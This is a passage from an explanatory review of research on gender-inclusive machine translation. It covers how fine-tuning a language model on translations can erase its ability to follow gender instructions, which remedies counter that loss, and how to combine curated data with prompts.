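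The modes therefore give speakers control but don't raise average accuracy. They help people whose voice leads the system to choose the wrong gender, including some transgender speakers and children, and people who don't want software to infer their gender. However, speakers can choose only masculine or feminine forms.

The study compares the original model, a model trained on corrected data, and a model trained on corrected data that is also given a chosen gender. It does not test the choice alone because the original model cannot respond to a mode. The voice-only and three-mode versions also had different training data, so the difference between them is not purely the effect of the choice.

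### Inclusive guidelines added to inclusive training

*Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) tested all four arms in Polish, mainly on rewriting. The researchers wanted models to mark all genders explicitly instead of using masculine words such as *nauczyciel* ("teacher") for everyone. Experts rewrote passages from laws, news, parliamentary debates and other texts by hand, which gave 23,532 training examples for rewriting and 1,728 for translation between Polish and English. The researchers also wrote a long system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) that cast the model as an editor and explained which inclusive forms suit which kind of text.

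They fine-tuned seven models with LoRA. These are the rewriting results for the best one, a Polish model called Bielik 11B. Precision is the share of the model's changes that match the experts' version, and recall is the share of the experts' changes that the model made.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| English guidelines only | 1.6% | 13.6% | 2.9 |
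| Polish guidelines only | 1.5% | 9.3% | 2.5 |
| Training only | 63.9% | 56.3% | 59.9 |
| Training and English guidelines | 52.3% | 51.6% | 51.9 |
| Training and Polish guidelines | 29.2% | 50.3% | 37.0 |

The interaction is about −10 points for the English guidelines and −25 for the Polish ones. A ceiling effect cannot explain this, because an F1 of 59.9 leaves plenty of room to improve. The combination was worse than training alone, so the conclusion holds on any scale. Wróblewska and Żuk report that the guidelines also failed to improve the other fine-tuned models, although they generally helped the untrained ones. The Polish guidelines mainly hurt Bielik's precision, meaning the model made many more wrong or unnecessary changes.

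The "training only" and "both" rows come from separately trained models, and every training example for the "both" models included the guidelines. One possible reason for their lower scores is that the training loss also covered the prompt. Long guidelines make up much of each example, which may have left less weight for the corrections.

The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a user adds guidelines to a model trained without them. The result could differ, since *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* found that fine-tuning for translation can weaken a model's response to gender instructions. The study also doesn't include a model fine-tuned on ordinary rewriting examples, so some of the large gain from training may come from practice at editing part of a text without changing the rest, which the original model did badly.

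The translation results cover the same four arms but don't measure gender accuracy. These are Bielik's scores for translating English into Polish, with both the request and the guidelines in English. The second metric, chrF, compares sequences of characters rather than words.

| | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 27.4 | 65.3 |
| Guidelines only | 32.1 | 68.5 |
| Training only | 35.0 | 55.9 |
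| Both | 26.0 | 58.9 |

The training and the guidelines each raised BLEU when used alone, but combining them lowered it below the score with neither, an interaction of −13.8. The guidelines added about three chrF points with or without the training, so the interaction was close to zero, but the training lowered chrF by more than nine points. Wróblewska and Żuk attribute the poor translations to the small number of translation examples, and suspect that training on them overwrote some of the model's earlier ability.

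Research on related tasks also tends to present the two methods as alternatives. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025), a study on labelling the emotions of people in image captions, describes one method that adds "Disregard any gender bias you have" to the prompt and another that fine-tunes Mistral on captions that differ only in gender. The prompt used for fine-tuning resembled the original prompt.

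## How fine-tuning for translation can disable gender instructions

Fine-tuning a language model on translations can make it ignore instructions about gender, even as its translations improve. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect and tested ten ways to prevent it. The training data was ordinary translated text rather than data curated for gender, but a developer who combines curated data with prompts faces the same risk.

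### The experiment

Researchers at the language-technology company AppTek started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model that already follows instructions. They fine-tuned one copy on a million Spanish–English examples and another on a million Arabic–English examples, with half of each set in each direction. The texts came from public collections that include UN documents, TED talks and film subtitles. Every example included the same plain request to translate into the target language.

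They then gave each model 600 English sentences from MT-GenEval, half about men and half about women, and asked for a translation with the opposite gender. For "He participated in many campaigns and was a decorated soldier", the prompt would say that the person should be female and that all gendered words should match, regardless of the pronouns. Translations passed MT-GenEval's usual check if they contained no reference words of the unwanted gender.

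Asking for the opposite gender to the one in the source sentence tests whether a model can control gender, not just translate. If the prompt had asked for a male soldier, a model could have passed by translating "he" and ignoring the instruction.

| Gender control | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English training, tested in Spanish | 51.5% | 17.8% |
| Spanish–English training, tested in German | 57.0% | 9.2% |
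| Arabic–English training, tested in Arabic | 61.0% | 24.0% |
| Arabic–English training, tested in German | 57.0% | 8.5% |

The original model was far from reliable at following gender instructions, but fine-tuning removed most of the ability it had. The losses were largest in German, which appeared in neither training set, so the models had not just learned patterns specific to Spanish or Arabic text.

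The 17.8% score in Spanish probably overstates how well the model still followed gender instructions. A translation passes automatically if it contains none of the listed words, so a model that ignored every instruction would still score above zero. Most of the methods tested in Spanish scored between 16% and 20%, which suggests that a model would score roughly that much by ignoring the instructions.

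The fine-tuned model seems to have followed the English closely for both genders, giving more weight to the pronoun and much less to the instruction. When the English was about a woman and the prompt asked for masculine forms, only 17.3% of the Spanish translations passed, so more than 80% still contained feminine words. A model with a strong masculine default would have passed much more often, so the low scores do not mean that the model became more biased. Following the English closely is useful when the source specifies a person's gender, but not when a user needs to supply it.

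### Why quality scores miss the loss

The training would have looked successful on standard tests. For Spanish and English, COMET rose from 86.0 to 87.0 and BLEU from 26.7 to 30.4. For Arabic and English, COMET rose from 84.4 to 86.7 and BLEU from 26.4 to 32.9. Quality in German fell by less than half a COMET point in both cases.

COMET scores did not reflect the problem on the gender test either. In Spanish, the score fell only from 83.1 to 83.0, while gender control fell by 34 points.

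Other translation instructions stopped working too. When the prompt asked for formal or informal Spanish, the share of translations with the requested tone fell from 86.6% before fine-tuning to 56.1% after, close to the roughly 50% expected if the instruction had no effect. Requests for a shorter translation produced one 80% of the time before fine-tuning and 21% afterwards.

### Remedies

Scholz and colleagues compared methods that developers use to limit forgetting. The table shows some results for the Spanish–English training. "General abilities" is the average score on eight tests of skills such as mathematics, coding, reading and following instructions.

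| | General abilities | Gender control, Spanish | Gender control, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8 | 51.5% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.8 | 17.8% | 9.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 65.1 | 18.2% | 8.5% |
| LoRA | 61.3 | 16.4% | 7.5% |
| Selective projection decay | 60.2 | 38.5% | 38.8% |
| About 900,000 general examples added | 60.0 | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| 800 gender and 800 general examples added | 61.7 | 77.9% | 83.5% |

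Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier abilities, preserved general abilities best but did not help the model follow gender instructions. With this method, the model scored 72.1 on IFEval, a common test of general instruction-following, compared with 78.7 before fine-tuning and 53.0 after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who checked only IFEval could easily conclude that the model still followed gender instructions.

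LoRA, which trains small added matrices, did not help either. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, similarly found that methods like this had no clear advantage over full fine-tuning. They studied a different kind of forgetting, the loss of translation quality in languages missing from the training data. Forgetting depended mainly on the model's size relative to the amount of data.

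Selective projection decay was the best method that used no gender examples. It pulls a group of weights back towards its original values only when training seems to be moving the group in a harmful direction. In Spanish, the resulting model followed 47.0% of requests for feminine forms, slightly more than the original model, but only 30.0% of requests for masculine forms, about half the original rate. In Arabic, average control was 29.7%.

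Another method averages the weights of a translation model and a model trained on general, gender and formality examples. This left gender control at 34.3% in Arabic. The paper reports 23.4% for Spanish but lists the same set of figures for German, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

Only including gender instructions in the training data fully restored gender control. This took 800 gender examples, divided evenly among Spanish, German and Arabic, which made up less than 0.1% of the training data. Some 900,000 general examples had not fully restored it. The gender examples did not improve control of formality, which scored 53.7%, slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning.

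### The same request in different words

The 800 examples came from the development part of MT-GenEval and used exactly the same prompt as the test. To find out whether the models had learned to follow gender instructions in general, the researchers repeated the training with a reworded prompt but kept the test prompt the same. The reworded prompt meant almost the same thing, since it too asked for male or female forms regardless of the original pronouns. In these comparisons, the training data also included 800 formality examples and 800 general ones.

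| Gender control | Ordinary fine-tuning | Examples with the test's wording | Examples with other wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish–English training, tested in Spanish | 17.8% | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| Spanish–English training, tested in German | 9.2% | 83.5% | 17.5% |
| Arabic–English training, tested in Arabic | 24.0% | 69.4% | 20.2% |
| Arabic–English training, tested in German | 8.5% | 79.9% | 37.3% |

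Rewording the instruction removed nearly all the benefit in Spanish and Arabic. Some of it remained in German after the Arabic–English training, but control was still well below the original model's 57.0%. Scholz and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the model memorising the prompt.

The wording of the prompts may have made the effect look larger. The test prompt opens with almost the same words as the plain request used in the million ordinary examples, while the reworded prompt opens differently. A model could learn to expect gender instructions after the new opening and a plain translation request after the old one. Testing the models on several unfamiliar prompts would show how much the wording matters.

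It is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because the formality prompt differed slightly from the plain request and also stopped working.

### Why the penalty may have failed

Two findings count against the explanation that elastic weight consolidation protected the wrong weights. First, gender control in Spanish was again 18.2% when the researchers estimated each weight's importance from gender and formality examples instead of general ones. Second, the important weights were spread across the model's layers in nearly the same way for both kinds of data, although individual weights could still differ.

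Scholz and colleagues offer another explanation as a hypothesis. Training on translations barely affects the weights behind skills such as mathematics, so a penalty can easily keep them close to their original values. The model uses the weights that control gender forms whenever it translates, so every training example pushes on them. A weight moves until the penalty balances the push. If two weights are equally important and training pushes one ten times as hard, that weight will end up roughly ten times as far from its original value. The researchers did not measure how far individual weights moved, so they could not test this directly.

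Four other methods for limiting forgetting used the model's predictions on the training examples, for instance by keeping them close to the original model's. With all four, gender control in Spanish was between 17% and 20%. The training examples contained no gender instructions, so these methods did not limit how the model's response to such instructions could change.

The gender results come from a single model with 8 billion parameters. They cover only masculine and feminine forms, so they do not show whether fine-tuning also makes the model less likely to follow requests for neutral wording. The study also did not test reinforcement learning or training on preference pairs.

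### Smaller training sets

A million examples is far more than most gender-curated sets contain, and a smaller set might do less damage. Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024) provide evidence on this in *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models with 7 to 65 billion parameters on translations. They used five worked examples in the prompt to make German translations formal or informal, but did not test gender instructions.

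After fine-tuning on only 18,000 examples, the smallest LLaMA model's accuracy on informal translations fell from 98.2% to 86.2%, while its COMET score from German into English kept improving until 36,000 examples. Larger training sets caused larger losses of control, and accuracy on formality was almost unrelated to COMET. The models also got worse at using earlier sentences to choose the right pronoun for an object, and Falcon 40B's accuracy fell from 91% to 85%. Earlier sentences often contain clues to a person's gender too, although the study did not test those.

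Stap and colleagues reduced the loss of formality control without using formality examples. They mixed the translations with an equal amount of ordinary text in one language, keeping its paragraphs intact. Fine-tuning on translations alone had lowered accuracy by up to 19.8 points for formal German and 11 points for informal German. With the mixture, accuracy fell by 2.5 points for formal German and 0.7 points for informal German.

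General data was much less effective in the later study, where adding 900,000 general examples left formality control in Spanish at 59.5%. The reason is unclear because the studies differ in several ways. Stap and colleagues used models without instruction training, showed them worked examples rather than giving instructions, and added running text rather than questions and answers. Their result does not show that ordinary text would preserve a model's ability to follow gender instructions.

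Neither study shows whether fine-tuning on a few hundred gender-balanced sentences, like those of Saunders and Byrne, would disable gender instructions. The trend in Stap and colleagues' results suggests that smaller sets do less damage, but repeated training on a very small set can still change a model a great deal.

### Translation models that follow instructions

Many models specialised for translation have been poor at following instructions. *Tower+* (2025) reports a test that combines English-to-Chinese translation with several other instructions. Three specialised models, ALMA-R, GemmaX and Tower-v2, scored between 1.5 and 2.4 for following the instructions, while four general open models scored between 4.1 and 5.1. Tower-v2 translated almost as well as the general models. The largest Tower+ model, which its developers designed both to translate and to follow instructions, scored 4.9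 for following the instructions.

More recent models show that specialisation need not have this cost. *Hy-MT2* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Tencent trained a family of translation models with instructions at several stages:

1. Early training on translations included examples with instructions about matters such as terminology, style and format.
2. During reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives scores for its own outputs, ignoring an instruction lowered the score.
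3. In the last stage, the model also practised general instructions, with a general instruction-following model as its teacher.

The largest model in the next generation, described in *Hy-MT3* (2026), scored 86.7 on IFMTBench, which tests how well models follow translation instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.8 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 88.4. In 5,000 samples based on real use, 9.8% of the Hy-MT3 model's translations still had a problem with following instructions, compared with 16.5% for its predecessor.

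These results don't show that models still follow gender instructions after the training. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers seven kinds of instruction, including glossaries, style and computer code, but not gender. Tencent developed both the test and the models, and several of the instruction types in the training data also appear in the test. Strong scores on those types are consistent with Scholz and colleagues' finding that a model keeps following the kinds of instruction it is trained on, so gender control needs to be tested separately.

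Results on IFMTBench also support their warning about general tests. Across 15 models, rankings on IFMTBench and IFEval had a correlation of 0.92, mainly because large models did well on both and small ones did badly. Among the best eight, the correlation was only 0.65. Gemma 4 31B, a general model, beat the 7-billion-parameter version of Hy-MT2 by seven points on IFEval but scored 3.5 points lower on IFMTBench.

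Tencent's use of reinforcement learning may have helped, since a model that learns from its own outputs often forgets less than one that copies fixed translations. Scholz and colleagues cite several comparisons that found this, but also one in which reinforcement learning caused substantial forgetting. They note that none of these studies tested translation instructions. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a variant that rewards a model for matching the meaning of a reference rather than its exact words. For gender, such a reward would need another check, because *el doctor* and *la doctora* are so close in meaning that the wrong form might reduce the reward very little.

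### Training on several wordings

Scholz and colleagues leave open whether more varied instructions would preserve gender control under new wordings. Research on other tasks suggests that variety helps, but only to a degree. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with new tasks. Training with several wordings per dataset generally gave better results than training with one, especially for small models. Llama 3.2 1B's score with the least effective prompt rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

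The gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of performance with every method. For Llama 3.1 8B, the base version of the model that lost its gender control, several methods that used multiple wordings lowered the worst-case score. Most of the tasks had short answers, so the figures may not apply to translation.

The order of the examples also mattered. The most reliable method used only one wording in each batch (the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights). When a batch contained every wording of the same example, the wordings pushed 57% to 64% of the weights in conflicting directions.

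*Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports reinforcement learning experiments on translation in which instructions built from a few narrow templates improved results on similar data but generalised poorly. A more diverse set of instructions produced stable gains that carried over to other data.

One study seems to provide evidence against this. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, always with the same instruction, then tested them on paraphrases of that instruction. Fine-tuning reduced the variation in performance between paraphrases by 54% to 71% in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but made no reliable difference at 8 billion.

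A model can respond consistently to Choi's paraphrases and still lose gender control. The paraphrases all asked for the task the models had been trained on, so a model could do well, and become more consistent, by ignoring the wording. A gender instruction requires a different translation from the one the model would otherwise produce, so a model that ignores the wording will fail to follow it.

### Advice for combining curated data with prompts

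The following advice is an inference from these studies, and none of them tested it as a whole. A developer who plans to fine-tune a model on curated translations and later give it gender instructions should include such instructions in the training data, in many different wordings. Here are some invented examples:

| Prompt | Translation to learn |
|---|---|
| Translate into Spanish: "The nurse finished her shift." | *La enfermera terminó su turno.* |
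| Translate into Spanish. The nurse is a man. "The nurse finished the shift." | *El enfermero terminó el turno.* |
| Use feminine forms for the nurse in your Spanish version: "The nurse finished the shift." | *La enfermera terminó el turno.* |
| Put this into Spanish without marking anyone's gender: "The nurse finished the shift." | *El personal de enfermería terminó el turno.* |

The first example has no gender instruction, so it also trains the model to follow the source. The second begins with the same words as the first, which should keep the model from learning that those words mean no instruction will follow. The last covers neutral wording, since training on one kind of instruction may not help with another. Sentences about two people would also help, because models can apply one person's gender to the other.

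Most of the instructions should specify a gender that the source leaves open. Scholz and colleagues' test measures control clearly because the model has to contradict the source, but few users need it to do this. A model trained heavily on such contradictions might also follow mistaken instructions more readily.

The developer should set some wordings aside before training and use them only for testing. The developer should also run the test on the original model, since a score of 50% after training could be a loss or an improvement. A test of 100 sentences is enough to reveal a drop from 50% to 18%, because the margin of error for that difference is about 12 points.

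If the fine-tuned model still follows fewer gender instructions, the developer can keep the original model for requests that specify a gender. In Scholz and colleagues' study, this would have lowered COMET scores by about one point in Spanish and two in Arabic. But the original model followed only 50% to 60% of the instructions, so the developer would also need to check its translations. Rescoring is another option, but the model that chooses the gender forms would still have to respond to the user's instruction.
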